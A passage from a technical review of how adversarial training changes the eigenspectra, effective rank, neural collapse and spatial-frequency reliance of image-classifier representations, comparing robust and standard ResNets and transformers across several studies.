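For a fairer comparison, Kong and colleagues drew 166 units at random from one layer of each ResNet and showed the networks 1,250 of the photographs from the macaque study. The exponents of both robust and standard networks were still below the macaque value, and they fell further as image resolution increased. It also took more directions to account for 75% of the variance in the networks than in the macaque neurons.

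Matching the number of units does not control for their positions. The experimenters recorded with a linear array of electrodes, so neurons recorded together probably responded to nearly the same part of the image, whereas units drawn at random from a convolutional layer respond to many different parts. Given Townley and Bonner's findings on position, this difference alone could produce a lower exponent in the networks, even if their channels and the cortex had identical spectra.

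It is also unclear whether a higher exponent makes a network a better model of the cortex. Kong and colleagues' robust networks had higher exponents than their standard counterparts and predicted V1 better. But Townley and Bonner found that networks with lower exponents were better models of the visual cortex, and Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation between a layer's participation ratio and its error in predicting neural responses. Robust networks may predict V1 better for reasons unrelated to how fast their spectra decay.

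### Depth and the choice of images

In standard networks, α changes with depth, and the pattern differs between architectures. Ghosh and colleagues found exponents mostly below 1 in the intermediate layers of convolutional networks and near 1 in the deepest layers. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, exponents were mostly above 1. A standard transformer can thus have a larger exponent than a robust convolutional network. The transformers had no adversarial training, so we can't tell from these results whether the small rise in the ResNet pairs also occurs in transformers.

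Whether eigenvalues decay faster or slower with depth can depend on the images. Canatar and colleagues passed 135 images of textures and 3,200 images of objects on natural backgrounds through a ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity perturbations. Eigenvalues decayed more slowly in early layers than in late ones for the textures, but more slowly in late layers for the objects. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so a statement such as "early layers have slower decay" applies to a particular network and set of images.

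Kong and colleagues used photographs for both image sets in their paired comparison. Adversarial training affects how a network treats fine detail, so the difference between robust and standard networks could well be larger or smaller for images of textures.

Spectra may not follow a single power law. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2025) fitted two successive power laws to the spectrum of each hidden layer in a multilayer perceptron, a network without convolutions, and averaged over ten training runs. With ordinary training, the exponent of the first power law increased from layer to layer. The second power law, which covers the smaller eigenvalues, decayed more slowly than in networks trained with GAL, a method in which layers learn locally. The paper attributes the weaker robustness of ordinarily trained networks to this slower decay. However, the two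 training methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

If the spectra of convolutional layers also follow two power laws, a single fitted α depends on both exponents and on where the spectrum switches from one to the other. For example, if a layer's early eigenvalues follow an exponent of 0.5 and its later ones an exponent of 1, adversarial training could raise the fitted α by moving the switch from the 300th eigenvalue to the 200th, without changing either exponent. Plots of the difference between the spectra of a robust and a standard network would reveal this shift, which can't be seen in a table of fitted exponents.

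### The directions change as well

An eigenspectrum does not show what its directions represent. Canatar and colleagues separated the effects of the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors for a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with an L2 budget of 3. They used linear regression to predict the responses of V1 neurons from the activations of a layer, and expressed the prediction error as a sum over the layer's eigenvectors:

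$$E = \sum_i W_i\,E_i(\lambda)$$

Here W_i is the share of the neurons' response variance along the i-th eigenvector. E_i is the factor by which the regression reduces the error on that share. For a given number of training images, E_i depends only on the eigenvalues. Directions with large eigenvalues are easier to learn from, so the error is low when the neurons' responses lie mostly along them.

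This formula gives the error of a hybrid that combines the eigenvalues of one network with the eigenvectors of the other. The robust network's eigenvectors gave a lower error in all 16 stages analysed. Which network supplied the eigenvalues made almost no difference in the first eight stages, but it also affected the error in the last eight.

In the early layers, where Kong and colleagues reported higher exponents, the change that improves the prediction of V1 cannot be seen in the eigenspectrum. This does not settle which change makes the network robust, because the hybrids exist only in the calculation and nobody can test them with adversarial attacks. The V1 data also contained only 135 images, too few to give a tail as long as the one Kong and colleagues fitted.

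The two ResNet-50s came from different software libraries and may differ in more than adversarial training. The standard network had a clean accuracy of 80.63% on ImageNet, compared with 56.25% for the robust one. Some of the difference between their eigenvectors could come from this accuracy gap.

Canatar and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones with random weights. In the last ResNet-50 stage they analysed, the eigenvalues decayed much faster in the untrained network than in the trained one. Fast decay can therefore occur without useful features, and ordinary training can slow it considerably.

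### Effective rank by block

More recent work on adversarial training has used effective rank, measured in each residual block of a network. Ye and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 that starts with its eight blocks at a quarter of their usual internal width. At regular intervals, they decide which block to widen:

1. Attack a batch of images and record the output of each block.
2. Average each channel over all positions, which leaves one row per image and one column per channel.
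3. Subtract the column averages and compute the effective rank from the singular values.
4. Divide the effective rank by the block's current internal width, and widen the block with the highest result.

The idea is that a block is short of capacity if its output varies in many directions relative to its width. Under a 20-step attack with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, growing the network this way raised accuracy from 51.70% to 53.28%, with about 25% fewer parameters than the ordinary network. The full method reached 56.94%, but most of that gain came from an added term that stabilizes training, which brought even a network of fixed size to 56.05%. Combining that term with widening the blocks in a fixed order gave 56.52%. Choosing blocks by effective rank therefore added only 0.42 percentage points, which could be within the variation between training runs.

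The growth rule also favours some blocks for reasons unrelated to robustness. An early block has 64 output channels and starts with an internal width of 16, so its score can be as high as 4. The last block has 512 output channels and starts with a width of 128. If a batch contains 128 images, the effective rank can't exceed 127, so the last block's score is always below 1.

Ye and colleagues report how wide each block became but not the effective ranks, and they did not measure a standard network, so their results don't show whether adversarial training raises or lowers effective rank. Even with those numbers, the comparison with Kong and colleagues would be indirect, because one group averaged over positions and used attacked images, while the other kept positions separate and used clean images.

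*Complexity Matters* (2024) found that adversarial training methods reduced "effective dimensionality" by 19% to 31% on average in ResNet-18 and two wider networks. That measure assigns one number to a whole model, so it can't be compared with the effective rank of a layer's activations. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which counts features instead of directions, found that adversarial training lowers the count in early layers and can raise it in late ones.

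Greater robustness can also accompany a higher effective rank. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compared transformers trained with different optimizers. Over three training runs, the Muon-trained models generally had a higher effective rank throughout the network, and their ten largest directions held a smaller share of the variance. Their features were also more robust. The study varied the optimizer rather than the training images, so it doesn't contradict the ResNet comparison, but it is evidence against treating a concentrated spectrum as a general sign of robustness.

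Spectra of clean images also don't show how a layer responds to an attack. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) studied this in networks without adversarial training, using 20 copies of ResNet-18 for each setting. Ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur raised dimensionality in the early layers, and adversarial perturbations raised it more. Adversarial training might reduce this increase while hardly changing the spectrum for clean images. Testing this would require attacking both a standard network and its adversarially trained counterpart, ideally with perturbations of the same size, and comparing their spectra on the attacked images.

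## The last hidden layer

In both standard and robust networks, eigenvalues can fall far more steeply in the last hidden layer than in the convolutional layers. The classifier can only take weighted sums of this layer's activations, so the network has to separate the classes by this point. Training therefore ties the variance of this layer to the labels more directly than that of any earlier layer.

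### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly. The loss can still fall, because the network can still become more confident. As the loss approaches zero, the activations of all training images in a class shrink toward a single point, the class mean. The class means, measured from the average of all activations, approach equal lengths, and the angle between every pair approaches the same value, the widest possible for that number of classes. With C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives about 96 degrees for ten classes. Papyan and colleagues called this process neural collapse.

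Collapse is a matter of degree, and according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), it begins before the training error reaches zero. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) proved that the loss and its gradient limit the variation within classes in a very wide three-layer network, so the variation is small when both are small.

The layer's covariance matrix is the sum of Σ_B, the covariance of the class means, and Σ_W, the average covariance of the activations around their own class mean. Measured from the overall average, the C class means add up to zero, so they span at most C − 1 dimensions. In the symmetric arrangement, they vary equally in all C − 1 dimensions. As Σ_W shrinks, the eigenspectrum therefore approaches C − 1 equal eigenvalues followed by zeros.

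For CIFAR-10, this means nine large eigenvalues, each with about 11% of the variance, followed by a drop. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, found this shape in ResNet-18s under standard training, adversarial training and TRADES. Their drop comes after the tenth eigenvalue because they did not subtract the average activation, and leaving it in adds one more large eigenvalue.

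The table shows how incomplete collapse affects the two counts of directions, assuming ten classes in the symmetric arrangement, a layer of 512 units, and within-class variance spread evenly over all 512 directions.

| Within-class variance as a multiple of between-class variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 17.4 |
| 1 | 34 | 130 |

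The effective rank rises much faster than the participation ratio because it gives more weight to small eigenvalues. A decay exponent α fitted from the tenth eigenvalue onward would not reflect the change, because in each of the last three rows the tenth to 512th eigenvalues are equal and α is 0.

### Collapse under adversarial training

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training leads to the same arrangement. They trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs, long enough for the adversarially trained networks to classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly even under attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They repeated each run three times.

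Their main measure of collapse divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance along each direction in which the class means differ, then adds up the ratios. The sum is zero when collapse is complete. Other measures track whether the class means have equal lengths and whether the angles between them are equal.

In the standard networks, the activations of clean training images collapsed to their class means, and random noise of the same size as the attack hardly changed this. Adversarial perturbations broke up the classes by moving activations from their own class mean to near another class's mean, where they pointed in nearly the same direction as the wrong mean.

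This kind of failure can leave the eigenspectrum unchanged. Suppose an attack moves every image exactly onto the mean of the next class, and images of the last class onto the mean of the first. Accuracy falls to zero, but the images still occupy the same ten points, with the same number at each, so the layer's covariance matrix is the same. Su and colleagues ran a targeted attack that shifted classes in this circular way. The attacked images formed looser clusters at unequal distances from the centre, so their spectrum would differ somewhat from the clean one, but their class means still pointed in almost the same directions.

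In the adversarially trained networks, the representations of clean and attacked training images collapsed onto the same class means, but those of the attacked images remained more spread out around them.

TRADES led to much less collapse. The measures were about ten times as large as after adversarial training, for both clean and attacked images, although both terms of the loss had approached zero. Su and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the objective suggests a reason. Adversarial training pulls the attacked versions of all images in a class toward one point, because they share a label. The second term of TRADES doesn't use labels, so it can be small even when two images of the same class are far apart. Only the term for clean images pulls them together, and in these experiments it had a sixth of the other term's weight. Varying the relative weight of the two terms would test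 this explanation.

The two methods have different consequences for effective rank. If a standard network and an adversarially trained one both collapse fully on CIFAR-10, the effective rank for clean training images approaches 9 in both, so comparing them shows no effect of adversarial training. A TRADES network should have a higher effective rank. For example, if its within-class variance is 0.1 times the between-class variance instead of 0.01, the effective rank in the table is 17.4 instead of 9.9. The actual effective rank can't be calculated from the collapse measure, which ignores within-class variance outside the nine directions that separate the classes.

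Training with TRADES produces a less collapsed network than ordinary adversarial training, but the TRADES network was more robust in Singh and colleagues' tests. At a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 51.9% with TRADES and 42.2% with ordinary adversarial training. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification doesn't require collapse.

Many robust networks never reach the stage at which Su and colleagues measured collapse. Long adversarial training tends to cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers therefore often stop training early. A network stopped early has a higher training loss and less collapse, so the shorter training may give it a higher effective rank than a fully trained standard network.

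The result also depends on whether the images come from the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) showed that collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to test images. Su and colleagues found that test images were even further from collapse after robust training. So a robust network could have a higher effective rank than a standard one on test images, even if both have collapsed on their training images.

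### The same exponent at every budget

In a paper written for a university course, Schaeffer and colleagues compared decay exponents in this layer across four ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 with L2 budgets of 0 (standard training), 0.25, 0.5 and 1. All four had exponents near 4.

The images came from four altered versions of CIFAR-10. One contains mainly features that stay informative under attack, another contains mainly features that an attack can make misleading, and the other two consist of adversarial examples. The exponent was close to 4 for each version. The paper covers only one network per budget and reports no exact exponents for these networks, so a difference as small as the one Kong and colleagues found in convolutional layers could have gone unnoticed. But since standard training alone produces such steep decay, a large exponent in this layer doesn't distinguish a robust network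 from a fragile one.

These exponents were fitted to the 10th through 316th eigenvalues. If the nine directions that separate the ten class means have the largest variance, they correspond to the first nine eigenvalues, which the fit excludes. An exponent of 4 would then describe how quickly the variance within classes falls off, and would leave out most of what the classifier uses.

The paper places fractal codes above the theoretical bound on the exponent in one passage and below it in others. The confusion comes from the sign of the fitted slopes, since a slope of −1.5 is below −1 but corresponds to an α of 1.5, which is above 1. Codes are fractal when α is less than 1 + 2/d, and the paper's eleven fragile ImageNet networks are all above this bound.

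Collapse can't account for the exponents of the ImageNet networks. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a fully collapsed network with a wide enough layer would have 999 nearly equal eigenvalues. Its spectrum would be almost flat from the 10th to the 100th eigenvalue, the range used for the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues measured decay in this range, which shows that the networks were far from the symmetric arrangement, perhaps because similar classes, such as breeds of dog, have similar means. Decay this fast doesn't require recognizable images either. When they added noise to the photographs, the spectrum of an ImageNet ResNet-50 became steeper, and pure noise gave the steepest spectrum.

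Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, go further and argue that concentrated variance in this layer helps make networks fragile. They trained a four-layer convolutional network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes. The activations of its 84-unit last hidden layer occupied only two dimensions. With a different optimizer or with batch normalization, 20 directions held almost all the variance.

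Nar and colleagues also proved that if activations lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace away from the origin, training a linear classifier with the usual loss can place its boundary much closer to the training points than necessary. A small change in the activations could then change the prediction. But the proof concerns distances between activations, and they acknowledge that even a wide margin in this layer can correspond to a tiny change in pixels. Their argument gives reason to doubt that using fewer directions makes a network safer, but it doesn't explain why the activations of adversarially trained networks can collapse into few directions while the networks remain robust.

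### Why convolutional layers decay more slowly

Kong and colleagues' exponents were well below 1 in the convolutional layers of ResNets, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' were near 4 at the end of a ResNet. Depth explains part of the gap. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* measured the exponent α at every layer of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using the same 50,000 images and the same fitted range throughout. Before training, α was between 1.13 and 1.34. After standard training, it fell as low as 0.33 in the middle of the network, where the variance had become more spread out, and rose to 1.40 in the last layer, where the variance had become more concentrated.

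By Su and colleagues' measure of collapse, within-class variation shrank steadily with depth in both standard and adversarially trained networks, but more slowly in the adversarially trained ones. An adversarially trained network can therefore be less collapsed than a standard one at an intermediate layer, even if the two are similarly collapsed at the last layer.

Pooling widens the gap further. A ResNet applies global average pooling between its last convolutional layer and its classifier, replacing each channel's values with their mean. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) gives the example of 2,048 channels at 7 by 7 positions, where each mean combines 49 values. Flattening the layer into a list, as the ResNet-20 study did, keeps all 100,352 values.

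Suppose each value in a channel is the sum of a shared part, which is the same at all 49 positions, and a local part, which varies independently at each position, each with variance 1. If the channels are independent, flattening gives each channel 48 eigenvalues of 1 and one of 50. Pooling gives each channel a single eigenvalue of about 1.02. The local part makes up half of the flattened variance but only 2% of the pooled variance.

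Pooling can also change the exponent itself. In the earlier example of 64 channels at 3,136 independent positions, flattening gave an α of 0. Pooling would leave one eigenvalue per channel, so α would be 1 for the same network and images.

Theory for very wide networks gives a similar result. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that, compared with flattening, pooling shrinks most of the eigenvalues by a factor of roughly the number of positions. In networks that map different images to increasingly similar activations, pooling barely affects the largest eigenvalue. According to *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021), pooling favours slowly varying functions, so what survives it also tends to be stable when the image shifts slightly.

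A fit that starts at the tenth eigenvalue excludes the class means on CIFAR-10, but it can consist largely of them on ImageNet, which has many more classes. The ResNet-20 study started at the eleventh eigenvalue to keep the class means from dominating the fit. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues, 2023) left out the last block of its CIFAR-10 networks because collapse would have interfered with the effect of the training method it studied. It did measure the last block of transformers trained on ImageNet, where 672 to 903 directions accounted for 99% of the variance in standard networks.

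These factors don't explain every exponent. The last hidden layer of Schaeffer and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network had an α of only 1.03, even though the network had ten classes, the layer had no spatial positions, and the fitted range was the same as for their ResNet-50s. The network was much shallower than the ResNet-50s and may have been further from collapse.

Singh and colleagues tested how much the dominant directions matter for robustness. For each class, they selected the ten directions that contributed most to its score. They then removed every direction that no class had selected and attacked the networks with perturbations of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 1.0% to 4.4% in the standard network and from 42.2% to 43.3% in the adversarially trained one. Even with only the dominant directions left, a gap of about 39 percentage points remained. Most of the gap must therefore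 come from how far an attack can move an image's representation along those directions, which a spectrum computed from clean images does not measure.

At this layer, therefore, spectral differences between a robust and a standard network mostly reflect their training loss and the number of classes. To isolate an effect of adversarial training, a study would have to compare two such networks with the same classes and similar training losses, and pass the same images through both.

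## How training against perturbations removes fine image detail

The training labels largely shape the spectrum of the last hidden layer, but they don't explain why Kong and colleagues found slightly faster decay in the early and middle convolutional layers after adversarial training. The leading explanation is that adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail.

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes across the image, so low frequencies make up coarse shapes and high frequencies fine texture. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, note that these waves are the directions of an eigenspectrum computed from the pixels of natural images, and that variance usually falls as frequency rises. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues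 (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, attribute the sensitivity of ordinary convolutional networks to low frequencies to this fall in variance.

The perturbation budget is the same for coarse and fine image patterns. A perturbation too small to noticeably change a coarse pattern can be larger than the natural variation in a fine one. A network that relied on the fine pattern would be easy to fool, so training against such perturbations should reduce that reliance.

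### Shrinkage in linear regression

The effect is easiest to derive for a model that predicts a number y from an image x as a weighted sum w·x. An attacker may add any perturbation with an L2 length of up to ε. Let r be the residual, the difference between y and the prediction for the clean image. The most damaging perturbation lies along w and moves the prediction away from y by ε‖w‖. The worst-case squared loss is therefore

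$$\mathbb{E}\big[(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|)^2\big].$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved a version of this formula for any norm.

Now describe each image by its components along the directions of the pixel eigenspectrum, with variance λ_k along the k-th. Suppose that y is the sum of these components multiplied by true weights θ_k, plus noise of variance σ². If the residual is Gaussian with standard deviation s, its average absolute value is √(2/π) s, or about 0.8s, and the loss becomes

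$$s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon s\|w\| + \varepsilon^2\|w\|^2, \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2 + \sum_k \lambda_k (w_k - \theta_k)^2 .$$

The terms containing ε penalize the length of w and treat every direction alike. But a wrong weight on a direction adds little error if the direction has little variance. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives the best compromise:

$$w_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k + c}\,\theta_k, \qquad c = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon s/\|w\|}{1 + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\varepsilon\|w\|/s}.$$

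*Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) derives this result for Gaussian inputs without label noise. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) includes label noise but assumes that the inputs have the same variance in every direction.

The constant c is the same for every direction, so directions with variance well above c keep nearly all their weight, and directions with variance well below c lose nearly all of it. The table shows the effect for c = 0.1 when every true weight is 1.

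| Variance of the direction | Share of true weight kept | Variance contributed to the prediction, standard training | Variance contributed to the prediction, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.00008 |

If the residual's standard deviation is half the length of w, a budget of about 0.22 gives c = 0.1. That budget is roughly a fifth of the standard deviation along a direction with variance 1, but more than twice the standard deviation along a direction with variance 0.01.

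Ridge regression, which adds a penalty of c‖w‖² to the ordinary squared loss, gives the same shrinkage, and so does training on images with random noise of variance c in every direction. This helps explain why random noise is such a weak substitute for an attack. Noise of length 0.22 spread over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image has a variance of 0.000016 per direction. A direction of variance 0.01 would keep 99.8% of its weight after training on this noise, compared with 9% after training against an attack of the same length.

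The similarity to ridge regression is limited because c depends on the trained weights as well as the budget. Xing and colleagues proved that, without label noise, adversarial training doesn't shrink the weights if the budget is below one threshold, and sets them all to zero if it is above a second, higher threshold. When all variances are 1, these thresholds are about 0.80 and 1.25. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that when a model has more parameters than training examples, adversarial training over a range of small budgets produces the smallest weights that fit every example exactly.

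The shrinkage changes the shape of a spectrum only if the variances are unequal. In the setting of Javanmard and colleagues, all weights shrink by the same factor, so the relative importance of the directions stays the same. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) found something similar for linear classifiers in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. When all features had the same variance and training examples were plentiful, every kind of adversarial training they considered performed equally well. With several groups of features, performance depended on the kind of training, and a classifier could protect some directions without losing clean accuracy.

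### From a predictor to a layer

Suppose the variances of a layer's inputs fall as k^(−a), and the layer multiplies the k-th direction by a gain that falls as k^(−b). Variance scales with the square of the gain, so the output variances fall as k^(−(a + 2b)). Adversarial training raises the output's decay exponent, a + 2b, if it makes the gain fall faster.

The derivation above gives the weights of a single predictor that maps the image directly to the answer. Applying it to a hidden layer requires assuming that the layer keeps the input directions separate and that adversarial training shrinks the layer's gains by the same factors as the predictor's weights. A network need not meet these conditions. It could pass fine detail through the hidden layer at full strength and discard it in a later layer, in which case the hidden layer's spectrum would not change.

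Suppose the standard layer has a gain of 1 in every direction. Under the assumption, directions with variance well above c still have a gain near 1 after adversarial training, so the exponent there stays at a. Well below c, the gain is proportional to the variance, so b = a and the exponent is 3a. The gain therefore does not follow a single power law. If two layers share the shrinkage equally, each has the square root of this gain, and the exponent well below c is 2a after the first layer.

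For photographs, a is roughly 1, because power falls approximately as the inverse square of frequency while the number of waves up to a given frequency grows as the square of that frequency. The variance of the k-th wave therefore falls as about 1/k. With c = 0.1, the bend is at the tenth direction, and a fit from the 10th to the 999th eigenvalue gives an exponent of about 2.9 after adversarial training, compared with 1 before.

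Kong and colleagues found a far smaller change. An increase of 0.1 in the exponent requires b to rise by only 0.05, which lowers the gain of the thousandth direction by 29% relative to the first. The budgets are large enough to matter. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If their eigenvalues fell exactly as 1/k, the thousandth direction would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, less than a third of the common L2 budget of 0.5. The change is more likely small because early layers do only a small part of the shrinking, or because nonlinear networks resist attacks in some other way.

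The formula also depends on the norm. For an L-infinity attacker, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that training then sets many weights exactly to zero. The zeros fall on individual inputs, which are pixels here, rather than on directions of low variance. Training therefore favours weights concentrated on a few pixels, which cannot form a purely coarse pattern.

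Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, extended the idea to nonlinear classifiers. They approximated training on perturbed images with a penalty on the gradient g of the log-probability of the correct class with respect to the pixels:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^{\top}\Sigma\, g\big].$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the perturbations. The approximation holds when the perturbations are small and the classifier is nearly optimal. Like the linear formula, it restricts how the whole network responds to its input but does not determine which layer makes the adjustment.

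### What robust networks respond to

Kong and colleagues looked for the effect in single units. They showed each network Gabor patches, small striped patterns that fade out at the edges, in ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases. For each unit in the layer that best predicted V1 activity, they recorded the spatial frequency that produced the strongest response. They then compared the distribution of these preferred frequencies with the distribution measured in macaque V1, using a score that is higher for more similar distributions.

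| Architecture | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.763 ± 0.033 | 0.817 ± 0.032 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.771 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.036 |

The errors are standard deviations over 1,000 simulated experiments. The difference is about 1.5 standard deviations for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for ResNet-18. ResNet-18 was trained against much smaller perturbations, so the order of the two differences agrees with the linear theory, but two pairs of networks can't establish a trend, especially when the architecture differs between pairs. Many units in the robust networks still preferred the highest frequency tested. A unit's preferred frequency also doesn't determine how much of its variance comes from fine detail in photographs, where such detail is faint.

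Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, tested models on images with detail removed. They treated each colour channel as a matrix and set all but its k largest singular values to zero, which gives a rank-k image. Low-rank photographs usually look blurred. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 rose sharply between rank 50 and rank 100, although the added detail is hardly visible. A robust ResNet-50 reached its full accuracy at lower ranks. It was less accurate than the standard model on the original images but more than 20 percentage points more accurate on some low-rank ones. The pattern also held on CIFAR-10 and for several training budgets.

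An image's rank is only a rough measure of how fine its detail is. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, limits an image's rank, but a low-rank image can still contain very fine detail. Thin vertical stripes, for example, form a rank-1 image because every row is the same.

Li and colleagues directly tested which frequencies networks rely on, using hybrid images that combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class. As the dividing frequency rises, the low-frequency photograph contributes more of the image, and at some point the network switches to that photograph's class. Seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks all switched at lower dividing frequencies than standard networks, so they relied more on coarse information. The smallest perturbations that made them misclassify images were also coarser than those for standard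 networks.

These results fit the idea that some features are useful but not robust. Tanner and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label on clean images, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget. Fine detail can be useful. Jere and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the three largest singular values removed, and it classified 28% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

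### Coarse perturbations during training

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, found that throughout adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had most of their energy in low frequencies and hardly any in high ones. One might expect the opposite if adversarial training works by attacking fine detail.

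A network's margin in a frequency band is the length of the shortest perturbation within that band that changes the network's answer. Adversarial training raised the margins in all bands, most of all at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the standard network had roughly even margins across frequencies, which suggests that it used information from the whole range. The adversarially trained network ignored some of the fine features that the standard network used.

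The linear model can account for both the coarse perturbations and the loss of fine detail. Its attacker always perturbs along w, so directions whose weights have shrunk to nearly zero receive almost none of the perturbation. With c = 0.1 and equal true weights, a direction of variance 1 receives 100 times as much perturbation energy as one of variance 0.01. High-variance directions may also receive most of the perturbation early in training, because gradient descent from small initial weights learns them first.

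Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which a small shift of the training images along some directions makes the network insensitive to others. They trained a network on artificial points that it could separate either with a straight boundary along one direction or with an alternating pattern along another. When the gap between the classes along the first direction was tiny, the network used the alternating pattern and almost ignored the gap. Once the gap passed a certain size, the network abruptly switched to the straight boundary and stopped using the pattern, unlike a linear model, which shrinks its weights gradually.

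They also swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely swapped too, so they depend on the data and not just on the architecture. This supports an explanation based on image statistics. But the swap moves both the variance and the label information, so the experiment can't show which of them determines the margins.

Fine detail may also matter less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, margins at high frequencies were already much larger than the training perturbations, and these margins grew most. Enlarging them adds little protection against an attack confined to one narrow band, although an attacker who combines many bands needs a smaller perturbation. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the frequencies of attacks on different classifiers.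 A standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 classifier did. The transformer differed from its robust counterpart in relying more on middle frequencies.

The frequencies that fool a network also depend on its architecture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples caused the errors in convolutional networks, whereas low and middle frequencies were especially effective against transformers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested attacks limited to one range of frequencies on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Low-frequency and high-frequency attacks were both highly effective. The low-frequency attack succeeded on 79% of 400 samples, so a model of this kind could ignore fine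 detail completely and still be easy to fool.

### Training on coarse images

Relying on coarse information is not enough for robustness, so training on images without fine detail does not replace adversarial training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with only the lowest 16 by 16 of their 32 by 32 frequency components. The network became insensitive to high frequencies, and its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only about three percentage points. But *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also trained networks on low-pass images and found that they had no resistance to a 20-step attack.

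A numerical example shows how both results can hold. The example has 1,000 directions with variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, equal true weights and no label noise. A filter that keeps the coarsest quarter of the directions halves the length of w, and so halves how far an attack can move the prediction. Adversarial training with c = 0.1 shortens w to about a tenth of its original length. It removes most of the weight on fine directions, but it also reduces the weight on many fairly coarse ones, such as the hundredth, which the filter leaves unchanged. The adversarially trained model is therefore less accurate, losing about 48% of the variance it could have predicted, compared with 19% for the filter.

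Jere and colleagues got mixed results from training on low-rank images. On ImageNet, training on rank-50 images reduced the success rate of a 20-step attack from 95.9% to 74.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 70.2%. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and an attack counted as successful only if the network gave the class the attacker had chosen. On CIFAR-10, even training on rank-5 images reduced the success rate only from 99.9% to 99.3%. They acknowledge that adversarial training works better.

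Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that blurring images before classification is a useful defence. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured robustness. They used the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools a network, which can rise considerably without much effect on accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit. Training one network to match activity in mouse visual cortex raised this average from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255, but the network would still fail on nearly every image at the usual limit of 8/255.

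The most careful test so far is *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026). It starts with networks trained to match activity in different regions of the human visual cortex, which makes them more robust without adversarial training. Across these networks and several controls, robustness correlated positively with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87) and negatively with reliance on frequencies from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81). The correlation was even stronger (0.98) for a middle band from 28 to 56 cycles, which earlier work had identified as critical for human object recognition.

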